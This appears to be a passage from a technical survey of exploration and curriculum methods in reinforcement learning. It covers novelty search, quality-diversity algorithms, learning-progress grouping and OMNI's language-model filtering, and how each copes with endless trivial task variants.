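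Lehman and Stanley attribute this to their method of evolving networks, which starts with very simple ones and gradually adds connections. Chaotic wandering usually requires a complicated network, so it appears late in the search. The walls probably helped as well, because they limit all 400 numbers. A robot can get far from its neighbours in this space only by spending time in a distant part of the maze, which takes some skill at navigation. In the open maze, a robot could keep increasing its novelty without that skill.

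*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) also reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains and says that describing behaviour is the hardest part of the method.

### How the description decides what is new

The way behaviour is described determines which behaviours count as the same. Lehman and Stanley tried two ways of merging behaviours in the enclosed maze. First, they laid a grid over the maze and counted behaviours as identical if the robots stopped in the same square. They tried 24 grids, from two squares by two up to more than 16 million by 16 million, and only the two coarsest slowed the search noticeably. The slowest, with 16 squares, took 117,107 trials on average, compared with 35,109 for successful runs with exact positions.

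They then described each robot only by its distance from the goal. This merges robots on opposite sides of the maze if they are equally far from the goal, and novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. So merging many behaviours can be harmless if they are alike in the ways that matter, but it can make the search fail if it hides an important difference.

For the same reason, Lehman and Stanley suggest that it is probably best to merge dimensions of behaviour that are irrelevant to the objective. In the corridor, that would mean dropping the stopping place and keeping the door. The advice is sound, but it requires an objective, and an agent that sets its own tasks may not have one. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that this subjective choice of how to describe behaviour compromises novelty search, while Lehman and Stanley accept the choice as part of the method.

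Even in a simple game, a player's behavior may have no single natural description. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) uses two for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. One records how often a move in each direction follows a move in each other direction, and the other records which squares the player visits. Two players can look similar under the first and very different under the second.

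### Counting visits and maximising entropy

In reinforcement learning, a common way to reward novelty is to count visits. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, give the agent a bonus on top of the game's own reward:

$$r^+(s)=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(\phi(s))}}.$$

Here $\phi$ assigns each state $s$ to a group, $n$ is the number of visits to that group so far, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. Grouping is necessary because an agent that sees images may rarely see exactly the same image twice.

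The bonus falls only with repeated visits to the same group. If all amounts of wood belong to one group, the agent gets a tenth as much for its hundredth visit as for its first. If each amount has its own group, the agent gets the full bonus $\beta$ the first time it holds 100 pieces, just as it did for its first piece.

Tang and colleagues compared three ways of grouping screens in Atari games. The first applies a random projection to the raw pixels and keeps only the signs of the results, so that similar images tend to get the same code. The second was designed by hand for Atari games: it divides the screen into square cells and records the average colour of each, rounded to one of 20 levels per colour channel, so an object that moves by a pixel usually makes no difference. The third uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. These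 were the average scores after training:

| Grouping | Frostbite | Montezuma's Revenge | Solaris | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No novelty bonus | 2,869 | 0 | 2,758 | 121 |
| Raw pixels | 4,683 | 0 | 2,897 | 263 |
| Designed by hand | 3,150 | 238 | 1,201 | 616 |
| Learned code | 5,214 | 75 | 4,467 | 445 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are extremely rare, the bonus did not help with raw pixels but did help with the other two groupings. The hand-designed grouping worked best of the three in that game and in Venture, but in Solaris it did much worse than no bonus. Each score averages only three to five runs, but the differences between groupings are often larger than the effect of adding a bonus.

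A related approach is to maximise the entropy of the agent's visits,

$$H=-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g),$$

where $p(g)$ is the share of its time that the agent spends in group $g$. Entropy is highest when the agent divides its time equally among all groups. Suppose a house has nine bare rooms, each of which always looks the same, and a tenth with a table on which the agent can lay out silverware in 91 visibly different ways. If each distinct view is a group, there are 100 groups, and an agent with maximal entropy spends 91% of its time at the table. If each room is a group, it spends 10% of its time there.

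Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) make two objections to such measures in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. If the agent can reach everything, it ends up visiting everything equally often and its learning stagnates. If there are more things than it could ever encounter, the measure depends completely on how the designer groups or smooths them. The second objection is the serious one for trivial variation, because the supply of variants is endless and the agent can't visit them all.

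In one of the test environments in *CIG* (2026), an agent in a maze can give the walls new random colours at any time without moving. Every repainting can look like a new place if the groups depend on pixels, but repainting earns nothing new if they depend on the agent's position.

### Requiring a minimal criterion

Gomes (2013) notes that novelty search may spend much of its effort on behaviour that is novel but unfruitful. One remedy is to count novelty only for candidates that meet a minimal criterion:

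$$\text{score}(x)=\begin{cases}\rho(x) & \text{if } x \text{ meets the criterion}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the maze without outer walls, a sensible criterion would require the robot to stop inside the maze. This would have much the same effect as adding the walls, because the robot would no longer be rewarded for driving off into empty space.

The criterion doesn't filter out trivial variants that meet it. If robots in the corridor must open the door, they can open it and then stop at 40 cm, 50 cm or 60 cm. "Collect at least three pieces of wood" likewise allows four, five and six. The criterion applies to each candidate separately, but whether a candidate is trivial depends on what the agent can already do.

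A strict criterion can also hinder the search. In Lehman and Stanley's harder maze, robots have to go through areas far from the goal to reach it, so requiring them to stop close to the goal would eliminate those partway along the correct route. If no candidate meets the criterion, all of them score zero and selection is random. Gomes tests a progressive version, which tightens the criterion during the search. This makes it easier to get started, but someone still has to choose what to measure.

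Gomes also tests a weighted sum of novelty and performance. The sum penalises novel behaviour that performs badly, but a variant that performs as well as the original still gains from its novelty.

### Keeping the best candidate in each cell

Quality-diversity algorithms look for a collection of solutions that are both different from one another and good at something. The standard example is MAP-Elites. As *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (2026) and *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describe it, the algorithm divides the space of descriptions into a grid and then repeats these steps:

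1. It picks a solution from the archive and alters it at random.
2. It tests the new solution to get its description and its performance.
3. It finds the cell that matches the description.
4. It stores the new solution if the cell is empty or if the solution performs better than the one already there. Otherwise it discards it.

Variants in the same cell therefore compete. If the corridor's cells are a metre long, the robots that stop at 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm with the door shut all belong to one cell, which keeps only the best of them. A robot that opens the door belongs to a different cell. But if the cells are 10 cm long, each of the first four robots has its own cell and never competes with the others.

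Adding an irrelevant dimension has the same effect. With ten divisions per dimension, a grid over $d$ dimensions has $10^d$ cells. If one dimension records where the robot left a fork, the archive can hold ten copies of every useful behaviour, each with the fork in a different place.

The usual measures of success don't distinguish trivial variants from new skills. Coverage is the share of cells that are filled, and the QD-score is the total performance of all stored solutions. Ten near-identical solutions that each perform at 0.9 add 9 to the QD-score, while a new skill that performs perfectly adds 1.

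A grid with fixed edges has a limited number of cells, so an algorithm eventually runs out of new ones to fill. This stops trivial variation, but it also stops every other kind of novelty, which makes a fixed grid a poor fit for a system that is supposed to keep inventing things.

Grids also waste space because some cells are impossible to reach, as *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) points out. For example, if a walking robot is described by how much of the time each foot touches the ground, it can't reach the cell where neither foot ever does. The proportion of unreachable cells grows with the number of dimensions, which makes it harder to find the intermediate solutions that lead to the reachable ones. The paper proposes a form of competition that adapts to whatever descriptions occur, including learned ones whose range keeps changing. This avoids badly placed cells, but an irrelevant dimension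 would still make solutions look further apart than they are.

### Learning the description

A program could try to learn a good description. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) explains how an algorithm called AURORA does this with an autoencoder, which compresses the data from each trial into a short code that serves as the description. As the archive grows more diverse, AURORA retrains the autoencoder and adjusts how far apart two solutions must be to count as different. Paolo's *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (2022) presents a similar method for novelty search, and *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) combines learned descriptions with a structured grid.

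An autoencoder learns to reconstruct its data, so it tends to preserve whatever varies a lot in them, important or not. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, start instead from how often an agent finds itself in each situation and what it does there. For an agent with behaviour $\pi$, they define the occupancy measure

$$\rho^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(S_t=s,A_t=a\mid\pi),$$

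which is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$, averaged over time with less weight on later steps. AutoQD turns this into a description in three stages:

1. It converts each state and action into 100 numbers with random cosine functions and averages them over several trials. The distance between two agents' averages approximates the difference between their occupancy measures.
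2. It finds the four directions in which the agents in the archive differ most, giving more weight to agents that perform well.
3. It divides each direction into ten, which makes a grid of 10,000 cells, and runs a quality-diversity algorithm on it. As the archive changes, it updates the four directions five times.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested AutoQD on six simulated robots. To compare methods, they used hand-designed descriptions, mostly based on when the robot's feet touch the ground, to sort each method's solutions into a grid. On every robot, AutoQD had a higher QD-score than all five alternatives, including one that had used the hand-designed descriptions during its search.

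The results for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, show why a high QD-score isn't enough:

| Method | Cells filled | Effective number of behaviours | Mean reward | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | 238 | 5.3 | 903 | 3,392 |
| Hand-designed descriptions | 94 | 3.4 | 2,526 | 4,422 |
| AURORA | 66 | 5.8 | 1,669 | 4,399 |
| SMERL (trains ten skills to differ) | 6 | 3.6 | 2,032 | 6,280 |

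AutoQD filled by far the most cells, but its solutions earned the lowest average reward. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis watched the robots and found that many slid along close to the ground with small, rapid leg movements. These robots differed enough to occupy separate cells, but most were variations on one slow way of moving. On another robot, Walker2d, AutoQD mostly varied the movement of the lower joints and never discovered how to take large steps.

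This probably happens because AutoQD learns its description from what it has already found. Sliding is stable and easy to discover, so it fills the early archive. The four directions then capture the differences between ways of sliding, and the search looks for more ways to slide. Giving more weight to good solutions could strengthen this effect, but removing the weights made no significant difference on Walker2d. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis suggest using more dimensions or occasionally clearing part of the archive. Using more dimensions increased variety on a third robot, BipedalWalker, but lowered average performance.

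Some of the variety was useful. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis changed the friction or the robot's mass in BipedalWalker and measured how well the best solution from each method performed. Over the whole range of changes, AutoQD totalled 1,430 for friction and 296 for mass, compared with 1,204 and 114 for DvD-ES, whose solutions were nearly all alike. Variety therefore helped a little with friction and a great deal with mass. This is better evidence than a count of filled cells because it measures how useful the differences were.

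Averaging gives AutoQD some protection against noise. A flickering light that the agent can't affect contributes about the same to every agent's average, so it should barely change the distances between those averages. Descriptions based on simpler statistics have less protection. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) constructs irrelevant signals that fluctuate just like a robot's real sensor readings, and no method that looks only at the distribution of each signal can tell the irrelevant signals from the real ones.

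Identifying which signals the agent can influence would remove this kind of noise, but not trivial variants. An agent controls where it puts down a fork, so agents that put it in different places have different occupancy measures.

Other systems describe a task by embedding its text or by measuring how well various agents do at it. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), a language model writes the program that describes a robot's behaviour. The model is prompted to choose four relevant moments, such as the gripper's first contact with an object, and to extract information about each one. The model therefore decides which differences count, instead of the designer.

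## Grouping similar tasks so that they share one measure of progress

Measuring learning progress separately for every task is still a standard way to choose tasks, and *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it as a baseline. An older alternative is to group similar tasks and measure progress for each group. For example, if collecting different amounts of wood counts as one group, the agent stops favoring any of those tasks once it can collect wood reliably.

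### Ten variants, scored separately and together

Suppose a task list contains ten variants, "collect 1 wood" to "collect 10 wood", and one new skill, making a stone pickaxe. Learning progress here is the rise in the agent's success rate, without reweighting. With separate scoring, the system chooses tasks in proportion to their progress. With grouping, the pickaxe forms its own group, and the system chooses a group in proportion to its tasks' average progress, then picks one of those tasks at random.

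Suppose an agent divides its training among ten variants of one task and a pickaxe task, in proportion to its progress on each. At first, the success rate on each of the eleven tasks rises by 0.1. If each task is scored separately, the variants get 10/11 of the training only because there are ten of them. If the variants are grouped and scored by their average progress, the group's score is 0.1, the same as the pickaxe task's, so the group gets half of the training.

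Later, the agent has mastered nine of the ten variants. Its success rate is rising by 0.3 on the remaining one, "collect 10 wood", and still by 0.1 on the pickaxe task. If each task is scored separately, "collect 10 wood" gets 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the training. If the variants are scored as a group, their average progress is only 0.03, so together they get 0.03/0.13, or about 23%.

| Stage | Wood's share of training, scored separately | Wood's share, scored as a group |
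|---|---|---|
| All eleven tasks rising by 0.1 | 91% | 50% |
| Nine variants mastered, the tenth rising by 0.3 | 75% | 23% |
| All ten variants mastered | 0% | 0% |

If an eleventh variant then appears, followed by a twelfth, separate scoring gives each of them 75% in turn. In a group of $n$ variants with one still improving, the whole group gets

$$\frac{0.3/n}{0.3/n+0.1}=\frac{3}{n+3},$$

which is 3% when $n=100$. An endless supply of variants therefore can't trap the agent as long as they all stay in one group. This works only because the system averages progress within the group. Adding it up would give the same shares as separate scoring.

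The calculation starts from existing groups. In practice, a system has to form the groups itself, and methods differ mainly in how they do this.

### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) introduced Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, a method for robots that learn to predict the results of their own actions. It groups similar situations so that a robot's prediction errors are compared only with its earlier errors in the same group. Some earlier robots compared their latest errors with those from shortly before, whatever they had been doing at the time. When such a robot switches from something hard to predict to something easy, its error drops and it earns a reward, even though it has learned nothing.

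The method describes each situation by a list of numbers, which are the robot's sensor readings and the settings of its next action. It then works as follows:

1. All experiences start in one region. When a region contains more than a fixed number of them, such as 250, it splits in two.
2. The split is a cut along one of the numbers, for example "sound frequency above or below 0.35". The system chooses the cut that makes the outcomes on each side as similar as possible. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of experiences, it minimises $|A|\,\sigma_A^2+|B|\,\sigma_B^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of experiences in $A$ and $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance of their outcomes.
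3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. Its learning progress is the fall in average error, typically averaged over about 25 experiences and compared with the same average 15 experiences earlier.
4. New regions inherit the list of errors from the region that split, so they don't start from zero.
5. To choose an action, the robot samples some possibilities, finds the region that each belongs to, and takes the one whose region shows the most progress. Some of its actions, typically 35%, are random.

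Oudeyer and colleagues first tested this on a simulated robot with two wheels, a loudspeaker and a toy. Low sounds made the toy move at random. Middle sounds made it stand still, so its distance from the robot depended on how the robot drove. High sounds made it jump to the robot. The first cut fell at a frequency of 0.35, just above 0.34, where the middle range began. The robot then concentrated on high sounds, whose effects were easy to predict, and later on middle sounds. Over 100 runs, it learned to predict the effects of middle sounds about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

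The playground experiment used a robot dog, Sony's AIBO, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The robot could turn its head, bite and hit, and five numbers controlled the details of these movements. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. The robot had no built-in knowledge that biting works only when it faces the right toy.

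In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot began by just moving its head. It then bit in all directions, hit out without looking at either toy, and eventually learned to bite one toy and hit the other. A run with the real robot took hours, so they trained a model of the playground on several thousand recorded actions and ran 200 simulations. The robot reached a period of repeated successful biting in every simulation, and of repeated successful hitting in 78%. In 34%, it went through the full sequence of looking around, then biting and hitting aimlessly before doing each successfully. Oudeyer and colleagues consider this high given the number of possible sequences, but they don't report how often a robot without the method would match it.

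The robot could have bitten the toy at many slightly different angles and depths, yet it moved on. The yes-or-no sensors probably helped, because they give the same reading for all successful bites, so the rule for dividing regions had no difference in outcome to separate them by. If a sensor had recorded the toy's exact position, slightly different bites would have had different outcomes, and the system might have put them in different regions. As with novelty search, the result depends on what the designer measures and in what units.

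### Grouping goals instead of actions

Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, adapted the method to deal with something close to trivial variation. A robot with many joints can produce the same result with many different movements, and they point out that a curious robot may therefore learn ten ways to push a ball forward when it could be learning to push the ball in ten directions. Their method, SAGG-RIAC, has the robot set itself goals, such as a place for its hand to reach, and divides up the space of goals instead of the space of actions. Different movements with the same result then no longer count as separate things to learn.

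For a robot arm, the competence $\Gamma$ of an attempt is minus the final distance from the goal divided by the starting distance, so it runs from −1 (no closer) to 0 (reached). The interest of a region is the change in competence over its last $\zeta$ attempts:

$$\text{interest}=\frac{1}{\zeta}\left|\sum_{\text{newer half}}\Gamma-\sum_{\text{older half}}\Gamma\right|.$$

A region splits after 50 attempts in the main arm experiments, or after 30 with a walking robot. The system tries a number of random cuts and keeps the one with the highest value of

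$$|A|\cdot|B|\cdot|\text{interest}_A-\text{interest}_B|.$$

The rule for splitting the goal space into regions favours cuts that separate fast progress from slow progress and leave a good number of attempts on both sides. The robot picks 70% of its goals at random within a region chosen by interest, and 20% at random from the whole space. For the other 10%, it chooses a region by interest and sets a goal near the one it has done worst at there.

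The walking robot had four legs, controlled by 24 settings. Its goals were positions and directions, in a space more than 25 times as large as the area it could reach. After 10,000 trials, it had travelled as far as 7.5 units sideways, compared with 2.5 for robots that chose goals at random or explored the settings directly.

With the simulated arm, the method learned well in goal spaces up to about 100 times the reachable area, but it did worse than random movement in larger ones. Baranes and Oudeyer conclude that a person still has to set rough limits on the goal space, which restricts open-ended learning.

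### Clustering goals that are images

Cutting along one number at a time doesn't suit images, because a single pixel tells the system very little. Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2020), in *GRIMGEP*, group images by content instead. Their agent moves around a simulated building. Its goals are images it has seen before, and it tries to get back to a similar view. For each new goal, the system does the following:

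1. It passes all the images seen so far through a network trained to detect objects, compresses the results, and sorts them into clusters.
2. It measures the absolute learning progress of each cluster, by comparing the newer and older halves of the cluster's recent record.
3. It picks a cluster, usually with a preference for high progress, but uniformly at random 20% of the time.
4. An existing method that favours unusual images picks a goal from within that cluster.

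The building had three rooms, 14 objects and a television. When the agent switched on the television, it showed photographs drawn at random from a set of 50,000, so it was almost impossible to reproduce a particular view. Kovač and colleagues tested two methods of picking unusual images, CountBased and Skewfit, with and without the clusters. The score measures how well the objects in the agent's final view match those in the goal, with 1 for a perfect match. The figures are averages over 15 runs.

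| Method of picking images | Score alone | Score with GRIMGEP | Television goals alone | Television goals with GRIMGEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountBased | 0.147 | 0.477 | 80% | 10% |
| Skewfit, weaker preference for novelty | 0.332 | 0.516 | 45% | 10% |
| Skewfit, stronger preference for novelty | 0.369 | 0.537 | 23% | 15% |

Kovač and colleagues also ran CountBased with the clusters but without learning progress, choosing every cluster equally often. The agent still didn't pick the television too often, so grouping alone prevented the flood of television images. But it spent much of its time on a clock. It started every episode facing the clock, so its early experience was full of clock images, and many of the clusters consisted mostly of them. With learning progress, the agent moved on to the other rooms.

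This is some evidence that the method also works on variants the agent can learn. Views of the clock are easy to reach, and once the agent had mastered them, their clusters presumably stopped showing progress. But the number of such views is limited. The experiment also shows a weakness of clustering. The images the agent sees most often can take up many clusters, and a large family of trivial variants could do the same.

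### Predicting progress without fixed groups

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) objects to fixed groups because using them means assuming that practice in one group doesn't help with another, and because they can hide differences in ability within a group. In the paper's method, also called MAGELLAN, the agent is a language model that learns to predict its own chance of success at any goal.

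They tested it in Little-Zoo, a text game in which a goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a list of the things in the scene. The agent grows a plant by watering a seed, a herbivore by giving it a grown plant, and a carnivore by giving it a grown herbivore. There are 25 kinds of thing and two verbs, "grasp" and "grow", and each goal names one thing to act on and four others, which gives

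$$2\times25^5=19{,}531{,}250$$

goals. Each of the 50 instructions therefore appears with 390,625 different sets of surroundings. Many of these goals are the same task with other furniture in the room, although a change of surroundings can also make a goal impossible, for example by removing the water.

MAGELLAN measures progress in three steps:

1. It keeps a record of the last 5,000 attempts and whether they succeeded.
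2. It regularly trains an estimator, which is a separately tuned copy of the agent's language model with a small network on top, to predict these results from the text of the goal.
3. It stores the last 100 versions of the estimator. The learning progress on a goal $g$ is the difference between the newest and the oldest:

$$|C_{\text{new}}(g)-C_{\text{old}}(g)|.$$

The agent chooses goals in proportion to this number, except for a share of random choices that falls from 100% to 20%. When the agent succeeds at one goal, training the estimator on that result also changes its predictions for similar goals, so these goals partly share a measure of progress without belonging to a defined group.

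In the main experiment, the agent made 500,000 attempts at 25,000 goals. Of these goals, 80% were impossible, 16% involved grasping, 3.2% growing plants, 0.7% growing herbivores and 0.1% growing carnivores. Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random, scoring every goal separately, and using hand-made groups, with eight runs for each method. MAGELLAN was the only method without hand-made groups to reach a 90% success rate in all four categories of possible goals. The hand-made groups led to faster learning, but one of them contained all the impossible goals, which made those easy to avoid.

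Scoring each goal separately left too little data per goal. The method keeps a record of up to 100 attempts at each goal and compares the two halves of that record, but 500,000 attempts across 25,000 goals is only 20 per goal on average. The agent mostly went back to goals it had already tried and got stuck on one type of goal before moving to the next.

The methods also differed in how well they predicted success at goals outside the training set. Separate scoring assumes a success rate of 0 for any goal the agent hasn't tried. For new grasping goals, this was wrong by 0.98 on average, because the agent could already do nearly all of them. MAGELLAN was wrong by only 0.01, so it largely avoids counting success at a new goal as rapid improvement when the agent could already achieve it. Its average error was higher for growing carnivores, at 0.30.

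The estimator had to learn which goals were similar. Its embeddings of the goals showed no clear structure before training, but afterwards they formed clusters by type of task and, for impossible goals, by the missing object. When Gaven and colleagues kept the language model's embeddings fixed and trained only the small network on top, the agent got no further than growing plants. The language model had only 248 million parameters, and a stronger one might start with better embeddings.

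### How large should a group be?

The methods decide the size of their groups in different ways, and none of the experiments was designed to test trivial variants:

| Method | What decides the size of a group | Main obstacle in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity | Number of experiences and similarity of outcomes | A toy that moved at random |
| SAGG-RIAC | Number of attempts and differences in progress | Goals out of reach |
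| GRIMGEP | Number of clusters, set by hand or by a statistical test | A television with random images |
| MAGELLAN | No fixed groups; the estimator learns which goals are similar | Impossible goals |

A group that is too large can hide a new skill. Suppose the system groups "place a table" with nine tasks for collecting different amounts of wood, because tables are made of wood. The agent has already mastered the nine wood tasks, while its success rate at placing tables is rising by 0.3. If the table task were scored separately, as in the earlier example with the pickaxe, it would get 75% of the training. Instead, the whole group gets 23%, and the table task gets a tenth of that, or about 2%. A large group can also hide forgetting. If success at one task rises by 0.3 while success at another falls by 0.3, the group's average doesn't change, so its measured progress is zero.

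Groups that are too large can also show progress where there is none. Early in one SAGG-RIAC experiment, the arm set almost all its goals in places it couldn't reach. The regions there were still large, and each included a small reachable strip at its edge, where the arm had done well. As the arm tried more goals in the rest of the region, its average competence fell. The interest formula uses the absolute change in competence, so it counted this fall as progress. The problem went away once the regions had split further.

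MAGELLAN doesn't use fixed groups, but it can make a similar mistake. In one variant, Gaven and colleagues used the same parameters for the agent and the estimator. The estimator then classed goals that involved growing carnivores as impossible, and the agent never mastered them.

If groups are too small, the trap returns. In the earlier example, ten variants spread over $k$ groups get $k/(k+1)$ of the training when everything is improving equally fast, which is 50% for one group and 91% for ten. Both methods that split regions create more groups as the agent practices, so an agent that keeps collecting wood will divide its wood-collecting into ever smaller regions. This is harmless while the agent has mastered everything in those regions, because their progress stays at zero, but it does harm when a split separates a new variant from the mastered ones.

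SAGG-RIAC's rule for choosing cuts tends to isolate a fresh variant from the tasks already mastered. Suppose the agent has mastered nine of the ten amounts of wood, "collect 10 wood" is rising by 0.3, and the agent has tried each task equally often. Counting tasks instead of attempts, a cut that isolates "collect 10 wood" scores $9\times1\times0.3=2.7$, while a cut down the middle scores $5\times5\times0.06=1.5$. Isolating the fresh variant scores highest of any cut, and the variant then gets 75% of the training again. The same rule would separate "place a table" from a group of mastered tasks, because it treats both cases alike.

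More accurate estimates don't solve this problem either, because even a perfect version of MAGELLAN's estimator, which would know the agent's exact success rate at every goal, would give each variant its own progress score. Zhang and colleagues' Crafter system came close to this by testing the agent on every task, and it still benefited from a separate filter for pointless tasks. MAGELLAN makes such measurements practical when there are thousands of goals. It should handle variants between which skill transfers almost fully, such as grasping the same object in different surroundings, but not those between which skill transfers only partly, because the agent really is improving at each of them.

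Grouping protects against trivial variants by ignoring the differences between them, so it works only if those differences don't matter. To keep "collect 10 wood" in a group and take "place a table" out, a system needs to know something about the tasks besides how often the agent succeeds at them. For Little-Zoo, the researchers supplied that knowledge by making the groups by hand.

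## Sorting tasks with a language model and down-weighting the boring ones

Most people can tell, without watching an agent practise, that collecting ten pieces of wood is much like collecting nine and that placing a table is a different kind of task. A language model learns some of this from human writing. OMNI, by Zhang and colleagues, therefore uses learning progress to find tasks the agent can learn, and a language model to judge which of them are interesting. They prefer a model to a formula partly because a measure tends to stop working once a system optimises it (Goodhart's law).

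### How OMNI sorts tasks

OMNI starts from the agent's success rate on every task and the learning progress calculated from it. It then sorts the tasks into an interesting set and a boring set:

1. It takes the unsorted task with the highest success rate and puts it in the interesting set.
2. It asks the language model which of the remaining tasks are boring for an agent that does well at this one.
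3. It moves those tasks to the boring set.
4. It repeats these steps until no unsorted tasks are left.
5. It multiplies the sampling weight of every boring task by 0.001 and leaves the other weights alone.

Suppose the list has six tasks with these success rates:

| Task | Success rate | Set | Sorted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Collect wood" | 0.95 | Interesting | Round 1 |
| "Collect 2 wood" | 0.90 | Boring | Round 1 |
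| "Collect 3 wood" | 0.80 | Boring | Round 1 |
| "Place table" | 0.40 | Interesting | Round 2 |
| "Place 2 tables" | 0.10 | Boring | Round 2 |
| "Make wood pickaxe" | 0.05 | Interesting | Round 3 |

In the first round, OMNI takes "collect wood", and the model marks the two tasks for collecting more wood as boring. In the second, OMNI takes "place table", and the model marks "place 2 tables" as boring. Only the pickaxe task is left, so OMNI adds it to the interesting set without querying the model again.

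"Collect wood" counts as interesting here even though the agent has almost mastered it. This does no harm, because the agent's learning progress on the task is low, so the task gets little training anyway. A task gets a lot of training only if it is in the interesting set and the agent is making learning progress on it.

Because the sorting starts with the highest success rate, the easiest task in a family usually represents the whole family. An agent can't collect three pieces of wood without collecting one first, so "collect wood" should have the higher success rate, apart from measurement noise. Unlike the grouping methods, OMNI can separate "place table" from the wood tasks even if the agent's success rates on all of them are similar.

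The procedure needs at most one question for each interesting task, so about 15 questions would sort Crafter's 105 achievable tasks. The answers can be reused, and Zhang and colleagues include stored GPT-3 predictions with their code. If all their runs used the same stored answers, the differences between runs reflect variation in training but not in the model's judgment.

### What a weight of 0.001 does

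Suppose the agent is making equal progress on 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones. Without the filter, the boring tasks get 90/105 of the training, or about 86%. With it, they get

$$\frac{90\times0.001}{15+90\times0.001}=\frac{0.09}{15.09}\approx0.6\%.$$

Each interesting task's share rises from just under 1% to 6.6%, about seven times as much.

Giving boring tasks a small weight may be safer than removing them, because it keeps a useful task available if the language model wrongly judges it boring. If the system removed that task, the agent would never practise it directly, however much the agent later improved.

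But with a weight of 0.001, the agent gets very little practice at a boring task while the interesting tasks are still showing progress. One boring task in the example gets about 0.0066% of the training, or 6,600 of the 100 million steps in a run. *Syllabus* (Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues, 2024), which repeated the Crafter experiment, reports that the agent has at most 300 steps to complete a task before it gets another. That allows about 22 full-length attempts in the whole run, which probably isn't enough to learn anything difficult.

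The small weight matters more once progress on the interesting tasks slows down. In the table below, each boring task has a weight of 1 before filtering, and the weight of each interesting task gradually falls:

| Weight of each interesting task | Boring share without the filter | Boring share with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 38% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

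Once the agent has mastered the interesting tasks, it will therefore practise useful ones that the model wrongly called boring. But it will also practise tasks that really are boring, and it can start too early. For example, an agent that has never managed to peel an egg shows no learning progress on that task, so if it has mastered all the other interesting tasks, it will go back to practising trivial variants.

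The weight also fails if the supply of variants is large enough. With 15 interesting tasks and $N$ boring ones, all showing equal progress, the boring share is

$$\frac{0.001N}{15+0.001N}.$$

This reaches 50% when $N$ is 15,000 and 99% when $N$ is about 1.5 million. Averaging progress within a group prevents this increase, because adding variants to a group doesn't raise its weight.

Another solution is to limit the total share of choices that go to low-priority tasks. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* does something similar with a list of 256 goals. Because its scores are imperfect, its main method makes 10% of its choices uniformly at random from the whole list. Each goal therefore gets at least about 0.04% of the choices, and a longer list wouldn't increase the 10% total.

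### Results in Crafter

The 15 interesting tasks in Crafter are to collect six materials, make a pickaxe and a sword from each of wood, stone and iron, and place a stone, a table and a furnace. The 90 boring ones repeat these tasks, with up to ten of each material and up to five of everything else. The list also contains more than 1,000 impossible tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran each method ten times, with these average results:

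| Method | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Repeats learned (of 90) | All tasks learned (of 105) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 46 | 55 |
| OMNI | 14 | 68 | 82 |

Each number in the repeats column is the difference between the other two columns. OMNI steered its agents away from repeats, but they still learned about 22 more of them than agents trained on learning progress alone, presumably because they practised collecting materials while working towards tools.

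Down-weighting the repeats could therefore do little harm to OMNI's results. If each repeat had required a lot of separate practice, OMNI's agents would probably have learned fewer of them. Learning progress alone would then have had the higher total for all 105 tasks, even if the repeats were useless.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version with an oracle, a filter that uses the researchers' own labels instead of a language model's. OMNI's agents learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks on average, so GPT-3's mistakes can have lowered that average by at most one. But the comparison with the oracle only tests whether GPT-3's labels match the researchers'. If the researchers mislabelled a useful task as boring, the oracle would contain the same error.

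### Chains of instructions

The variants in BabyAI are chains of short instructions. Of its 1,364 tasks, 1,024 are chains of five instructions, the maximum length, so an agent that picks tasks uniformly will spend most of its time on these even before it can follow a single instruction. OMNI also outperformed both uniform sampling and learning progress alone in BabyAI.

Learning progress can overvalue long chains. Suppose an agent's success rate on each single instruction rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and that success on one instruction doesn't affect success on the next. Its success rate on a chain of five then rises from $0.8^5\approx0.33$ to $0.9^5\approx0.59$. With the reweighting function $f$ from Zhang and colleagues' measure, the scores are

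$$f(0.9)-f(0.8)\approx0.015,\qquad f(0.59)-f(0.33)\approx0.114.$$

The chain scores nearly eight times as much as the single instruction, although the agent is improving only at following single instructions. The system therefore turns to long chains while the agent is still improving at the basic skills. This may be good practice if the order matters, but otherwise the agent learns nothing from the chains that it wouldn't learn from shorter tasks.

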